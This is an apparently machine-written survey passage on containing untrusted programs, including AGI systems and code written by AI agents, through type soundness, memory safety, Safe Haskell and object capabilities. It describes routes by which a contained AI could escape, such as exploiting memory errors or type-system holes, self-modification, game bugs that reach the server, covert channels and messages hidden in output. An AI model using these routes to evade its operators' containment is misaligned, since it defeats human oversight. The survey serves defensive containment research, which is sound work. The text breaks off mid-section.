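# Programming-language guarantees as a means of containing programs

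## What it means to contain a program by its language

To contain a program is to keep it from affecting or reading anything outside the limits that its operators set. On ordinary computers the operating system and the processor do most of this, by giving each running program its own region of memory and deciding which files and network connections it may open. A programming language can also help. If the language has no way to express a forbidden action, or its compiler rejects every program that contains one, no program in that language should perform the action, and nobody has to monitor for it at run time. This matters most for untrusted code, which may do harm by design or by mistake. People therefore run such code in a sandbox, a restricted environment that a language, a runtime, an operating system or the hardware can enforce. A runtime, such as the Python interpreter, is the software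 that executes a program and supplies its built-in services.

Babcock, Kramár and Yampolskiy (2016) applied the approach to AI in *The AGI Containment Problem*. They asked how researchers could safely test an artificial general intelligence (AGI), a system with roughly human ability across most mental tasks, before knowing what it would do. Their baseline strategy was to rely on the programming language's semantics, the rules that determine what each construct does. They wrote that, in principle, a program that contains no calls to network functions should be unable to make a connection, "even if it's a clever AGI that wishes it could".

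In practice, a language's guarantees can have loopholes. Much of the world's code is written in languages like C++, where a common mistake such as freeing the same memory twice can corrupt memory in ways an attacker can exploit. Haskell and Rust are safer, but programs written in them usually call libraries written in less safe languages. Even if every library were replaced, the hardware would still be a loophole, because some computations can cause faults in memory chips. Researchers have already caused such faults from JavaScript.

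The baseline argument therefore requires that the source text contain no network calls, that the machine execute only what that text describes, that every library meet the same standard, and that the chips behave as documented. One of the paper's examples shows how a program could do things its source text doesn't describe, even if its developers wrote no hostile code. In the example, a system learns to play Super Mario Brothers for the highest possible score. Human players have already used bugs in the game to execute code of their own choosing. A capable enough AI player could do the same, then find another bug in the underlying software and end up executing code on the server.

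Babcock, Kramar and Yampolskiy (2017), in *Guidelines for Artificial Intelligence Containment*, were more specific about languages. Their model was the Java sandbox, which they described as a sound type system with memory safety, meant to keep out new code. (A type system is sound if a program that passes its checks never performs an operation its types rule out.) Keeping out new code matters because a program's source shows what the program can do only if no other instructions can get in while it runs. They thought that Lua with the Torch7 library and Python with the Theano library, both popular for machine learning at the time, might support such a sandbox, but noted that both include C components that "might make them insecure". They based this judgement on the packages' design and tested neither.

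Neither paper proposes relying on the language alone. The guidelines list it alongside physical disconnection, operating-system sandboxes, virtual machines and instruction-level emulation. They advise combining methods from different categories, because methods in the same category tend to have the same limitations.

### Confinement before AI

Lampson described the underlying problem in *A Note on the Confinement Problem* (1973). A customer gives private data to a service program that somebody else owns, and wants to be sure that the program will not pass the data to its owner. The simplest sufficient rule is total isolation, under which the confined program calls no other program. The 2016 baseline is a narrower version that forbids only network calls.

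Lampson also used a language to meet one requirement of confinement, that a program keep no information from one call to the next. An ALGOL procedure meets this requirement if it declares no persistent variables and refers to no global ones, which anyone can check by reading the code.

Total isolation was impractical because programs need services from the supervisor, the counterpart of today's operating-system kernel. Lampson replaced it with a rule of transitivity, which says that if a confined program calls another program that the customer does not trust, the called program must also be confined. The 2016 remark about unsafe libraries is a special case of this rule. Nobody can confine the supervisor, so the customer has to trust it.

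Deleting the network functions from a language leaves open some of the leaks that Lampson listed, because they involve no forbidden call. A service can encode data in the bill it sends. It can also vary how much it computes and how much it reads or writes, while another program on the same machine recovers the message from changes in the system's performance. Lampson called the latter a covert channel, one not intended for communication, and doubted that any rigorous method would find every channel in a system of even moderate complexity.

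Schneider, Morrisett and Harper argued for shifting enforcement from kernels to languages in *A Language-Based Approach to Security*. They started from two classic principles, that each program should have only the access its task requires and that the enforcing mechanism should be small and simple. Early kernels were small, but the source of Windows 2000 ran to millions of lines. Kernels also enforce coarse rules. They typically rely on a reference monitor, which observes a program and halts it just before it breaks a rule, and a monitor can act only on events that reach it. A program's requests for files and connections reach the kernel, but operations on objects that exist only inside the application do not. A compiler works with the program's own functions, modules and types, so it can enforce rules about them.

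Schneider and colleagues also proved a limit on monitors that is directly relevant to Lampson's problem. A monitor can enforce "never open a connection", because each execution either breaks that rule or does not, but it cannot in general enforce "never reveal the secret", because whether information flows from one variable to another depends on what would have happened with different values. A program's text describes all its possible executions, so they hoped that type systems could handle such rules.

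### Memory safety and the trusted computing base

A program is memory-safe if it accesses only its own memory, stays within the bounds of each object, and doesn't use an object after releasing it. The *Safety* glossary for Carbon, an experimental successor to C++, calls staying within bounds spatial safety and accessing an object only during its lifetime temporal safety. Its definition of memory safety also includes reading memory as the right type, initializing it before use and coordinating access between threads, so people who call a language memory-safe may mean slightly different things. The National Academies' *Cyber Hard Problems* (2025) gives Go, Rust and Java as examples of languages with both memory safety and type safety, and says C has neither.

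Memory errors can affect network access indirectly. A running program stores, among its data, the addresses of instructions it will execute later. An attacker who overwrites one of those addresses can divert the program to other instructions, which may open a connection that appears nowhere in the source. The rules of the language then no longer apply. Watson, Baldwin and colleagues (2025) stress in *It is time to standardize principles and practices for software memory safety* that a single error, perhaps one line among millions, can give an attacker total control.

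Such errors come from unsafe code, in which the language's checks are suspended or absent. This includes all C and C++ code, the blocks that Rust programmers mark `unsafe`, and the native libraries that Java and Python programs call. Watson and colleagues consider some unsafe Rust unavoidable in practice, including in Rust's own standard library. They also point out that developers often write the runtimes of Java, JavaScript and Python in C or C++. A program can therefore follow every rule of a safe language and still trigger a memory error in the software that runs it.

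Governments now promote memory-safe languages. CISA's *New Guidance Released for Reducing Memory-Related Vulnerabilities* (2025), which the US cybersecurity agency issued with the National Security Agency, calls them the most comprehensive mitigation for memory-related vulnerabilities. That advice concerns mistakes made by honest developers. Containing a program whose author wants it to escape is harder, and the recommendation is not evidence that a language can do it.

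An address space is the memory that one process, or running program, can read and write directly. The processor keeps address spaces apart, but within a single one only the language separates one module from another. The trusted computing base is everything that must work correctly for a guarantee to hold. The US standards agency NIST's glossary entry, *trusted computing base (TCB)*, explicitly includes hardware and firmware along with software. For a language-based sandbox, it includes the compiler or interpreter, the libraries, the kernel and the chips. Schneider and colleagues hoped to make the language's share of it very small. In one design they describe, the compiler attaches a proof of safety to each program, so that users need to trust only the proof checker, and one such checker took about six pages of C. Few people run their code that way, and a browser's JavaScript engine, which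 its users have to trust, is far larger than such a checker.

### The path of a network request

Suppose a Python program on Linux contains the line `connection.sendall(report)`, where `connection` is a socket, an object representing one end of a network connection. `sendall` belongs to Python's standard library. Python's *socket* documentation describes the module as a thin translation of the Unix socket interface into Python objects, so the interpreter does little more than convert the arguments and pass them to that interface.

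A program reaches the kernel through a system call, the fundamental interface between the two. According to Ubuntu's *syscalls* manual page, programs normally make system calls through wrapper functions in the C library, which are often quite thin. The wrapper executes a special instruction, and the processor switches from running the program to running the kernel.

*The Path of a Packet Through the Linux Kernel* (Stephan and Wüstrich, 2024) traces the rest of the journey in version 5.10.8. The kernel receives a socket as a number, called a file descriptor, and uses it to find its own record of the connection. It gathers the identity of the process and its user, and at this point Linux Security Modules, add-ons such as SELinux, can block the traffic. The code for TCP, the protocol that provides reliable delivery, copies the data into the kernel's memory, divides it into segments and adds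 a header. The code for IP, which handles addressing, finds a route and adds another header. It also passes the packet through netfilter, the Linux firewall, both before the packet goes to the routing function and after routing is complete. The kernel then finds the hardware address of the next machine, queues the packet and places it in a buffer for the network card, which reads it from memory and transmits it.

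A language can intervene only at the start of this path, but it can make finer distinctions there than the kernel can later. A compiler can reject a program that imports the socket module, or let one module use a connection and deny it to another in the same process. The kernel cannot easily distinguish between modules, because a system call identifies the process it came from but not the module that caused it.

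On the other hand, the kernel's checks apply no matter how the request was made. A native library can execute the system-call instruction without going through Python, and so can code that an attacker has introduced through a memory error. The kernel also receives the actual destination, which may not appear in the source text because a program can compute an address as it runs.

Finding every network call in the source is also difficult, because Unix treats sockets much like files. The same `write` function that saves text to a disk will send it across a network if the file descriptor refers to a socket. A program that contains no network-related names could therefore transmit data if its process already held an open connection. Schneider and colleagues describe making file descriptors an abstract type as a remedy, so that a program can use only those the library has created and cannot use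 an arbitrary integer as one. Reflection, which lets a program find and call functions through names it assembles at run time, raises a similar difficulty, and policies for one of the Java tools they discuss had to forbid it.

A runtime can also leave a function out. Python's socket module is unavailable on WebAssembly, a portable instruction format for sandboxed programs, so a program that tries to use it there fails, whatever its author intended. This is a stronger safeguard than relying on a program that happens not to contain the call.

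### The AI's own code and the code an AI writes

Babcock and colleagues (2016) considered a case in which the AI is the program being contained. Human developers choose the language and write the source, and none of them wants the system to escape. The danger is that the running system departs from its source. The paper identifies two ways it could run arbitrary code within its own process. It could use a mechanism the developers gave it for modifying itself, such as the ability to write new modules. Or it could exploit a memory error, perhaps by "thinking about" a number that overflows an integer somewhere in its own code. A memory-safe language addresses only memory errors, and only to the extent that the libraries are also safe.

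Even a perfect language would leave much of an AI system's behaviour unchecked. A neural network's behaviour depends mostly on its numerical weights, and a type checker examines the code that multiplies those numbers, not the behaviour that results. It also doesn't check the content of the system's permitted output, so an AI might produce images that hide messages or exploit the software that displays them.

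In 2026, however, an AI agent (a model that acts through software tools) commonly writes the program and somebody else runs it. The model usually runs on other machines, and the language it is implemented in doesn't affect what the new program can do. The author of the source is now the untrusted party, so the operator can no longer rely on honest developers to leave out network calls. The operator has to prevent those calls even when the author can import any available library, open an unsafe block or call native code. Such an author could also search for compiler flaws that ordinary programmers would encounter once in many years. Restricting the language does little if the agent has another way to execute commands on the same machine.

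In exchange, the operator can require a small language with few libraries and no native code. A program that an agent writes to sort a table or check a calculation doesn't need the large numerical libraries that machine-learning systems depend on, or their drivers for graphics processors, which the 2017 guidelines single out for combining a very complicated attack surface with an unavoidable need for low-level access to the hardware. The closest precedents are the Java and JavaScript sandboxes, whose designers also had to assume that strangers had written all the code.

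## What proofs of memory safety and type soundness establish

Researchers prove type soundness once, as a theorem about the language, and it then covers every program that passes the type checker, including programs that nobody has read and programs written to cause trouble. An operator who accepts programs from an untrusted author needs a claim this general, because testing can show only that one program behaves well on the inputs that somebody tried.

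### Progress and preservation

The standard proof of type soundness, which Wright and Felleisen introduced in 1994, treats the execution of a program as a series of small steps. The notation e → e′ means that the expression e becomes e′ in one step, and ⊢ e : τ means that the type checker gives e the type τ. A value is a finished result, such as the number 7. The proof consists of two lemmas.

> Progress: if ⊢ e : τ, then either e is a value or e → e′ for some e′.
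>
> Preservation: if ⊢ e : τ and e → e′, then ⊢ e′ : τ.

In a type-sound language, a well-typed program that has not finished always has a next step that the language defines, and taking that step leaves a program of the same type. The program therefore never gets stuck, meaning it never reaches an unfinished state for which the language defines no next step. In a language with changeable memory, the proof also gives each memory cell a type and shows that the cell always holds a value of that type.

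A small program with an array shows why stuck states matter:

```
let a = [10, 20, 30] in a[2 + 5]
```

A program can define `a` as an array of three integers and then read element `2 + 5` of it. The checker gives `a` the type "array of integers" and `2 + 5` the type "integer", so the whole program has the type "integer". The first step of execution puts the array in place of `a`, and the second replaces `2 + 5` with 7. Both steps preserve the type. The program must now read element 7 of an array whose elements are numbered 0, 1 and 2. If the language's only rule for reading arrays applies just to valid positions, this expression is not a value and has no next step, so the progress lemma is false.

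The language's designers can repair the progress lemma in two ways. They can make the types record each array's length, so that the checker rejects the program. More commonly, they add a second rule that a position outside the array leads to `error`, a final state that ends the program, and they amend the lemma to allow that outcome. The C standard has no such rule and leaves the result undefined, and the compiled program will typically read whatever is at the corresponding address.

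In most safe languages, a program can still try to read element 7 of an array that has no such element. Type soundness guarantees that the attempt has a defined outcome, but this guarantee depends on a check made while the program runs. The type checker itself rejects expressions such as `7[0]`, which use a number as if it were an array. If a program could do that, it could use any number as an address and read the memory there.

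Fredrikson's *Lecture Notes on Memory Safety & Sandboxing* uses a simpler language that has no types and whose memory is one array of U cells. A program in this language is memory-safe if no execution aborts at a memory read or write. Programmers can ensure this by placing `assert(0 ≤ e < U)` before every access to cell e, so that an out-of-range address stops the program at the assertion. But such a program can still read every cell, including those that belong to someone else. To confine code from an advertising network, Fredrikson narrows the assertion to sₗ ≤ e ≤ sₕ, where sₗ and sₕ are the ends of a region set aside for that code. The code then cannot access memory outside its region, but an attempt to do so also halts the program that hosts it.

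Neither lemma limits what a program may request by calling the functions it is given. A call that sends data over the network has a type and a next step like any other call, so a sound language allows it. In *Software isolation*, Leroy (2022) divides language-based isolation into two components: a safe language with its execution environment, and a restricted API, which is the set of functions the environment offers the program. Soundness proofs concern the first component, but the second depends on them, because removing a function from the API achieves little if a program can still reach the function's code through a memory error.

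### Memory safety as isolation

Fredrikson's sandbox separates code by ranges of addresses. A memory-safe language can separate it object by object. *The Meaning of Memory Safety* (Azevedo de Amorim, Hriţcu and Pierce, 2017) proves how much isolation this gives. Its example is a program with an image decoder and a window object. The decoder works on image buffers and has no reference to the window. In C, a buffer overflow in the decoder could still change the window. A memory-safe language prevents this, even if the decoder's author was careless or hostile.

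They proved this for a small language in which programs allocate, read, write and free memory. A pointer in this language is a pair (i, n), where i identifies a block of memory and n is a position within the block. Pointer arithmetic changes n but not i, so a program cannot use it to reach a block it was not given. Each identifier acts as a capability, an unforgeable reference that names a resource and grants the right to use it. Trying to access a position outside the block, or a block that has been freed, stops the program with an error. Programs also cannot inspect identifiers, and every new block starts out filled with zeros, so a program cannot read what was previously stored there.

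The main theorem concerns a piece of code c. Let s₁ be the part of memory that holds c's variables and everything that c can reach from them, and let s₂ be the rest. Now replace s₂ with completely different contents, s₂′. If c runs once with s₁ and s₂, and once with s₁ and s₂′, one of three things happens:

- both runs go on forever;
- both runs stop with an error;
- both runs finish with the same result in the reachable part, apart from the identifiers of new blocks, and leave s₂ and s₂′ exactly as they were.

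The code therefore cannot alter memory that it cannot reach. It also cannot learn anything about that memory, because it behaves identically whatever the memory contains. Computer scientists call this property noninterference. Azevedo de Amorim and colleagues checked the proof with Coq, a program that verifies every step of a mathematical argument. They cite Heartbleed, a flaw in the OpenSSL encryption library, as a real violation of the principle. The faulty code read past the end of a harmless-looking array and leaked secrets from unrelated parts of the program.

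The theorem is useful for containment because it assumes so little about c. Separation logic, a method for proving facts about programs that manipulate memory, has a similar rule that works even for programs written in C, but somebody must first verify every memory access in the code. Nobody could do that for every program an untrusted author submits. In a memory-safe language, the operator needs to establish only what the code can reach.

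It can be hard to work out which memory a program can reach, because this includes the objects the host meant to hand over and whatever those objects refer to. Some languages make it harder. A JavaScript program can look up a global variable by a name it assembles while running, so a reader cannot tell from the text which variables it might change. Azevedo de Amorim and colleagues suggest that JavaScript's global variables are in this sense "memory unsafe", although most people regard the language as safe.

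They also concede that, strictly speaking, no real system has the properties they proved. Their model has unlimited memory and no clock. On a real machine, an allocation can fail because another part of the program has used up the memory. Java lets code catch that failure and continue, which reveals something about code it has no access to. Java's default `hashCode()` function also leaks information about memory addresses. If different websites caused the browser to use different amounts of memory, an image decoder that could observe addresses might infer which site the user was visiting.

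These weaknesses affect secrecy much more than integrity. Azevedo de Amorim and colleagues proved that if their language lets programs convert pointers to integers, but not integers back to pointers, code still cannot modify memory that it cannot reach. However, the code is no longer guaranteed to learn nothing about that memory. This matches Lampson's 1973 distinction between forbidden calls and covert channels, because memory safety is good at preventing corruption but does not close every channel through which information can leak. A loss of secrecy can still lead to a loss of integrity. For example, if a system grants access to anyone who supplies the right password, a program that can learn the password can soon change things too.

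### Extending a proof to unsafe code

Both kinds of proof assume that the whole program follows the rules, but Rust programs often break them internally. The basic rule of Rust's ownership system is that while several parts of a program share references to an object, none of them may change it. This prevents many memory errors, but some essential tools have to break the rule. A mutex, for instance, is a lock that lets several threads take turns changing the same data, so Rust's standard library implements it with unsafe code and provides functions for using it that are meant to be safe to call.

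Progress and preservation cannot cover programs with unsafe blocks, because the proof checks a fixed list of typing rules and code inside an unsafe block need not follow those rules. *RustBelt* (Jung, Jourdan and colleagues, 2018) solved this problem by defining types by behaviour. In its model, data has the type `bool` if it is a single value that is either true or false. A pointer that owns a value of type τ must point to a location that holds such a value and carry the exclusive right to use that location. A function has its declared type if, given arguments that fit their types, it performs no invalid operation and returns a result that fits. Unsafe code can meet these definitions because they depend on what code does, not how it is written.

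The proof has three parts. Jung and colleagues first showed that each of Rust's ordinary typing rules, as their model represents them, is correct under the behavioural definitions. They then showed that a complete program that satisfies those definitions never makes an invalid memory access and has no data races, in which two threads use the same memory without coordination and at least one changes it. These two parts need proving only once, but the third requires a separate proof for every library that contains unsafe code.

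To meet this obligation, someone must first define what it means to own a value of each of the library's types and what it means to hold a shared reference to one. For a mutex, the second definition requires that either the lock is closed and some thread has the right to the data, or the lock is open and that right is stored with it. Someone must then prove that every public function respects these definitions. Taking the lock must transfer the right to the caller, and releasing it must put the right back. A single public function that gave out the data without taking the lock would invalidate the whole library.

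Jung and colleagues completed such proofs, also in Coq, for versions of `Mutex`, `Rc`, `Arc`, `Cell`, `RefCell`, `RwLock` and several other standard components. If all the unsafe code in a program sits inside libraries with proofs, the program as a whole is safe. Testing each library separately could not show this. In 2015, for example, Rust's developers had to deal with a flaw, known as the Leakpocalypse, that arose when libraries that each seemed safe alone interacted.

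The result covers λRust, a language that Jung and colleagues designed to represent Rust's central features, because nobody had written a formal description of the full language. λRust simplifies the rules for when one thread's changes to memory become visible to other threads. Its mutex uses a simple lock that the researchers wrote, whereas Rust's relies on the operating system. λRust omits the cleanup that Rust performs after a program panics, or fails deliberately. It also omits traits, which declare that a type supports certain operations and are used in almost every real Rust program.

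Rust's treatment of traits was still informal in 2026. The Rust Project's *Project Zero*, a plan to fix every known soundness bug in the type system, includes writing a formal specification of how the compiler should reason about traits, so that developers can catch such bugs before release. Until that specification exists, a proof about the full language has no agreed account of traits to build on. Anyone can also publish a Rust library that contains unsafe code, and the proofs for `Mutex` and the other verified libraries give no assurance about the rest.

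### Gaps in the type systems of Java, Scala and Rust

A proof about a simplified language can be correct even if the full language is unsound. Amin and Tate (2016), in *Java and Scala's Type Systems are Unsound*, found an unsoundness in Java that had gone unnoticed for twelve years. They wrote short programs that turn a value of any type into a value of any other type, and Java's standard compiler accepted them.

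The programs exploit how the compiler reasons about generic types, which take other types as parameters. A Java programmer can declare a class `Constrain<A, B>` in which B must be a subtype of A. Suppose a program has an object of type `Constrain<U, X>`, where X is an unknown type that includes everything in T. Every T is then an X, and every X is a U, so it seems safe to use any T as a U. If T is "integer" and U is "string", no such object can exist, so the reasoning should be harmless. But Java also has `null`, a reference to nothing, which belongs to every class. A program can supply `null` in place of the object, and the compiler then treats integers as strings. Scala has a different feature with the same weakness.

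When Amin and Tate ran the Java program, it did not corrupt memory. The Java Virtual Machine, which runs compiled Java, does not support generic types, so the compiler removes them and inserts conversions that the machine checks as the program runs. One of these checks stopped the program with the error that an integer "cannot be cast" to a string. Amin and Tate called this fortunate but did not rule out indirect harm. For containment, the runtime check mattered more than the soundness theorem because it worked when the type system failed.

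Researchers had published many proofs about Java by then, but Amin and Tate explain that most of these kept the work manageable by using Featherweight Java, a small model that leaves out `null`. Later researchers added the relevant generic types to the model and proved the result sound, but nobody put `null` back. Each feature was harmless in the setting where somebody had studied it, and the unsoundness came from combining them. Somebody had reported the Scala version of the problem in 2008, but the developers postponed a fix and nobody recognised its wider significance.

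Rust's best-known soundness bug predates RustBelt, and the report of it has been open since May 2015. It too arises from a combination of features. Rust gives every reference a lifetime, the part of the program's execution during which the reference is valid. A reference to another reference is valid only if the inner one lasts at least as long as the outer one, so a function that takes such an argument may assume that it does. A second rule lets programs treat a function as having a different but compatible type. By combining the two rules, a program can call the function through a type that omits the assumption, and the compiler never checks it. Safe code can then hold a reference that the compiler considers permanently valid, even though the program may already have released the memory it points to.

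This failure is more serious than the one in Java because Rust checks lifetimes only during compilation. No runtime check catches the mistake, so the result is the kind of memory error that Rust is designed to prevent. The Rust Project describes its known soundness bugs as obscure and thinks they have rarely if ever affected systems in use, but it expects someone to eventually build an exploit on one of them if they stay open.

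Rust's developers have closed the hole for one class of functions. A complete fix is difficult because simple remedies would reject much correct code. The planned fix requires replacing the trait solver, the part of the compiler that decides which types have which traits, and then further work on how the compiler handles assumptions about lifetimes. In *Enabling the next-generation trait solver on nightly*, lcnr (2026), one of the compiler's developers, announced in August that the new solver was on by default in Rust's daily test builds after nearly four years of work. lcnr called it the largest single change to the compiler since its first release.

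Hexcat, a company of Rust compiler engineers, reports in its *Monthly updates* (2026) that the developers proposed in September to make the solver standard in version 1.101, which releases.rs' *Rust Versions* dates to 24 December 2026. Rust Blog's *Announcing Rust 1.100.0* (2026) does not list the solver among the headline changes in the stable version of 12 November. Adopting the solver will not fix the bug by itself. In September, Hexcat was still working out how to combine the new treatment of lifetimes with the existing one, and the Rust Project lists the check that would fix most bugs of this family as future work, without giving a year. The bug therefore remains open, in early December 2026, in the Rust that most people use.

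### Malicious source code

In its *Security policy*, the Rust Project assumes for all of its tools that a user's source code and the libraries it depends on are "fully trusted, reviewed and contain no malicious code". The project does not offer its compiler as a defence against hostile authors, and if compiling a malicious project leads to an attack, it does not count this as a vulnerability in Rust. It decides case by case whether to treat a soundness bug as a security vulnerability.

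The first part of the policy matters even if nobody runs the finished program. Rust packages can include scripts that run on the developer's machine during compilation, so an operator who compiles untrusted Rust may already be executing it. The second part explains how a bug can stay open for eleven years without being an emergency. Rust's guarantee exists to protect programmers from their own mistakes, so an obscure hole is a minor defect for that purpose, even though one hole is enough for an author who is deliberately trying to escape.

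Fixing the compiler would not be enough to make Rust contain malicious code. The forum user mbrubeck, in *TWiR quote of the week*, points out that a soundness bug in any third-party library would also let such code do as it liked without writing `unsafe` anywhere. He or she concludes that Rust's checks are "not a sandbox system that can place meaningful limits on malicious code", though this is one user's view and not the project's official position. RustBelt supports the argument, since its theorem applies only if every library with unsafe code has met its own proof obligation. An operator could forbid `unsafe` and allow only a short list of libraries that experts have verified, which would remove the problem with libraries but leave the known holes in the type system.

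### What the proofs take for granted

These theorems all describe mathematical models. To apply them to a program on a real computer, an operator must assume that everything beneath the program behaves as the model does. The earlier request for element 7 of a three-element array shows where each assumption is needed.

The compiler has to translate the bounds check correctly. Compilers routinely delete checks that they calculate can never fail, and if the calculation is wrong, they delete a check that the program needs. The source is still well typed, but the machine code reads past the end of the array. Leroy notes that where the compiler inserts the checks, as it does for WebAssembly, it belongs to the trusted computing base. He also describes an alternative, used by Google's Native Client, in which a separate verifier inspects the finished machine code and blocks it from running unless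 the protections are there. Users then have to trust only the verifier, much as with the proof checker that Schneider and colleagues described.

A proof of memory safety depends on the runtime recording each array's length correctly and keeping the array in memory as long as the program can use it. If a garbage collector, which reclaims unused memory, frees an array too early, the program has a reference that the proof rules out. A native library can also write past the end of an array that a safe program passes to it, so each such library would need a proof like the ones in RustBelt, and very few have one.

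These proofs assume that the processor and memory chips work as their manuals describe. A fault that flips one bit in a reference can make it point to a different object after every check has passed. Many processors also guess which instructions will come next and run them early, so a program might read an out-of-bounds array element before the bounds check finishes and leave a trace of its value in the timing of later operations. The proofs don't rule out either problem because their models don't include bit flips or timing.

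Researchers can turn some of these assumptions into theorems. Azevedo de Amorim and colleagues, for example, studied a monitor that tags each memory location and checks the tags on every access. They proved noninterference for an idealised machine with unlimited memory, and a slightly weaker version for a lower-level machine whose memory can run out. They had no verified machine-code implementation, so their proofs stopped one level above the program that a computer would run.

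If one of the assumptions is false, the theorem is still true, but it no longer applies to the program. The damage depends on which assumption fails. Timing leaks reveal secrets but don't alter memory. In Java, the virtual machine's own checks may catch a type error. Corrupted memory is the worst case, because it can let an attacker run instructions that appear nowhere in the source code, and then only barriers outside the language, such as the kernel's checks, still apply.

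## What it takes to prove that a program cannot reach the network

In a sound, memory-safe language, a program can still call any function that it can name, including one that opens a network connection. An operator who wants to rule this out needs a separate argument, which might establish any of three different claims:

- The source contains no network call.
- No execution of the program ever reaches a network call.
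- The program holds no authority to communicate, whether directly or by asking other code to do it.

The baseline strategy of Babcock and colleagues starts from the claim about the source, which anyone can check with a text search. In many languages that search proves little. The Python function below carries out one step from a list that the program reads from a settings file:

```python
import importlib

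def run_step(step):
    module = importlib.import_module(step["module"])
    function = getattr(module, step["function"])
    return function(*step["arguments"])
```

If the file names the module `socket` and the function `create_connection`, this code opens a connection, although neither name appears in the source. `import_module` can also load a file added after the review. If that file is a compiled extension, it contains no Python to search, and its machine code can make system calls directly. Programs with plug-ins often load code this way, so a reviewer would have no particular reason to be suspicious.

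A claim about every execution would cover these cases, but no algorithm can decide it for every program. To tell whether a program reaches a network call on its last line, a checker would have to determine whether the earlier lines ever finish, which is the halting problem. Practical checkers, including type systems, therefore reject programs they cannot verify, including some harmless ones.

A program can have the authority to send data over the network even if its own code contains no network call. Suppose the host gives a program a `log` object whose `write` method copies each entry to a server. The program can then send data by writing to the log. To show that a program has no authority to communicate, the operator must examine everything the host gives it and what those things can do. The operator doesn't have to read the program at all, which is a great advantage if an untrusted author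 keeps submitting new ones.

### Effects in Haskell's types

An effect is anything a computation does besides returning a value. Haskell records effects in types. A function of type `String -> Int` takes text and returns an integer, while a function that also reads a file or uses the network has the type `String -> IO Int`. A value of type `IO Int` describes an action that will produce an integer when the runtime carries it out. Programs join actions together with an operator of this type:

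```haskell
(>>=) :: IO a -> (a -> IO b) -> IO b
```

In Haskell, the `>>=` operator takes an action that produces an `a` and a function that uses the `a` to choose the next action. The result is another action, so its type still includes `IO`. The runtime carries out only `main` and the actions it includes. A pure function, which has no effects, can construct an action that would open a connection but cannot run it.

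An operator who receives a function `summarise :: String -> String` from a stranger can conclude from its type that running it never opens a connection only if nobody can convert an `IO a` into a plain `a`. Haskell's `unsafePerformIO` does this conversion. It runs an action in the middle of a supposedly pure calculation and returns the result with no trace of the action in its type.

*Safe Haskell* (Terei, Mazières and colleagues, 2012) identified such loopholes and defined a subset of the language without them. Terei and colleagues built this subset into GHC, the compiler most Haskell programmers use. One loophole lets programmers import a C function and declare it pure. This is useful for functions such as `sin`, but the compiler cannot check the declaration. Another is Template Haskell, which generates code during compilation and can reach parts of a module that its author kept private.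 A third, Generalised Newtype Deriving, reuses one type's code for another. Terei and colleagues used it to put 0 and −5 into a list whose module was supposed to accept only numbers above 1.

With the loopholes closed, a host can define its own narrower version of `IO`. A simplified form of their main example looks like this:

```haskell
module Restricted (Restricted, run, readAllowed) where

newtype Restricted a = Wrap (IO a)

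run :: Restricted a -> IO a
run (Wrap action) = action

readAllowed :: FilePath -> Restricted String
readAllowed path =
  Wrap (if permitted path then readFile path else return "")
```

The host requires each plug-in to supply an action of type `Restricted ()`. `Wrap` could turn any action into a restricted one, but the module's first line does not export it. A plug-in can therefore perform effects only through `readAllowed`, which checks the file name against the host's policy. The host offers no restricted action that uses the network, so no plug-in can reach it.

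Compiling a program in the safe subset contains it only if the host also requires it to have a restricted type. Terei and colleagues point out that a program of type `IO ()` can stay within the subset and still delete all the user's files. It can even read and write arbitrary memory, because they count such operations as ordinary effects. Safe Haskell makes types trustworthy, but the operator still has to choose one that excludes the unwanted effects.

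### How far Safe Haskell's guarantee extends

Safe code often needs libraries that use unsafe features internally. `ByteString`, for instance, manipulates memory directly to store text compactly, but its public functions behave like pure ones. Safe Haskell lets safe code import modules marked `Safe`, which the compiler checks, and modules marked `Trustworthy`, whose authors vouch that other code cannot misuse them. RustBelt proved such claims for several Rust libraries, but Safe Haskell requires no proof. The `-fpackage-trust` option restricts `Trustworthy` modules to packages that the operator has approved, but it is off by default, so the compiler accepts the label from anyone.

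Terei and colleagues had to mark about two thirds of the modules in `base`, the library that comes with GHC, as `Trustworthy`. They compiled more than 14,000 modules from Hackage, the main public collection of Haskell packages, and GHC classified 27% of the modules as safe. When they enforced the restrictions on language features but not those on imports, 83% of packages compiled. Although one percentage counts modules and the other counts packages, they suggest that most programmers avoided the dangerous language features but depended on libraries that GHC did not consider safe.

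The 2012 paper offers "no formal guarantee" that every loophole was closed. By 2021, Haskell developers knew of bugs in GHC's type checker that let supposedly safe code convert a value to an unrelated type, much as Amin and Tate had done in Java.

In the forum thread *Deprecating Safe Haskell, or heavily investing in it?*, Hécate (2022) asked GHC's developers to choose between the two because the status quo was causing constant complaints. One problem was that developers had to remember to forbid every new feature that could break the guarantee, and they had failed to forbid `DerivingVia`, a relative of Generalised Newtype Deriving, until May 2021. In the same thread, a co-author of the 2012 paper still thought Safe Haskell was a good idea but conceded that it "hasn't taken root" and said it would be plausible to retire it.

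GHC has kept Safe Haskell so far. In May 2026, Wolfgang Jeltsch submitted a change, *Turn Trustworthy into Safe in base where possible*, that replaces module authors' promises of safety with compiler checks in parts of the standard library. The *Safe Haskell* chapter in the 2026 development version of GHC's user guide still presents running untrusted code as a primary use. It also still bans Generalised Newtype Deriving, which Terei and colleagues had expected to allow once GHC's developers fixed it.

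The guide recommends compiling unreviewed code inside a container or as a user with few privileges, because some compiler options can start arbitrary processes. An operator who relies on Haskell's types to contain a program therefore needs an operating-system sandbox to compile it safely.

### Object capabilities in E and Joe-E

Python's `import socket` and Java's `new File(name)` work anywhere in a program. This is ambient authority, power that any code can use without being given it. Object-capability languages remove it by representing every outside resource as an object, which a program can use only if it holds a reference to that object. Code can get a reference by creating a new object or by receiving one from code that already has it. Memory safety prevents code from forging a reference.

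The authority of a piece of code is therefore at most

> the set of objects reachable from the variables it can use.

Azevedo de Amorim and colleagues proved that code cannot affect memory it cannot reach. The same kind of reasoning applies to files and connections when they are objects too. Code may be able to do less than this reasoning allows, because an object may expose only some of what it holds. For example, a log object that contains a file may let its users add lines but not delete any.

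E was an influential early language of this kind. It is dynamically typed, so it enforces many of its rules while a program runs. Mettler, Wagner and Close brought the approach to Java in *Joe-E* (2010), and the Caja project brought it to JavaScript. Every Joe-E program is a valid Java program, and a verifier checks its source against additional rules.

Their example of untrusted code is an image decoder that a user downloads as a plug-in. Its only method takes an array of bytes and returns a bitmap. Byte arrays contain no references to files or connections, and Joe-E gives the plug-in no other way to obtain them, so it cannot send packets or write to the disk. Joe-E also requires the decoder to be immutable, so it cannot keep data from one image and reveal it while decoding the next. The verifier thus enforces what Lampson wanted, which was for confined programs to keep no information between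 calls.

Java's standard library is the main obstacle. Mettler and colleagues went through parts of it and allowed only methods that grant no authority beyond what their arguments already carry, a process they call taming. The class `File`, which represents a file or directory, shows how much care this needs:

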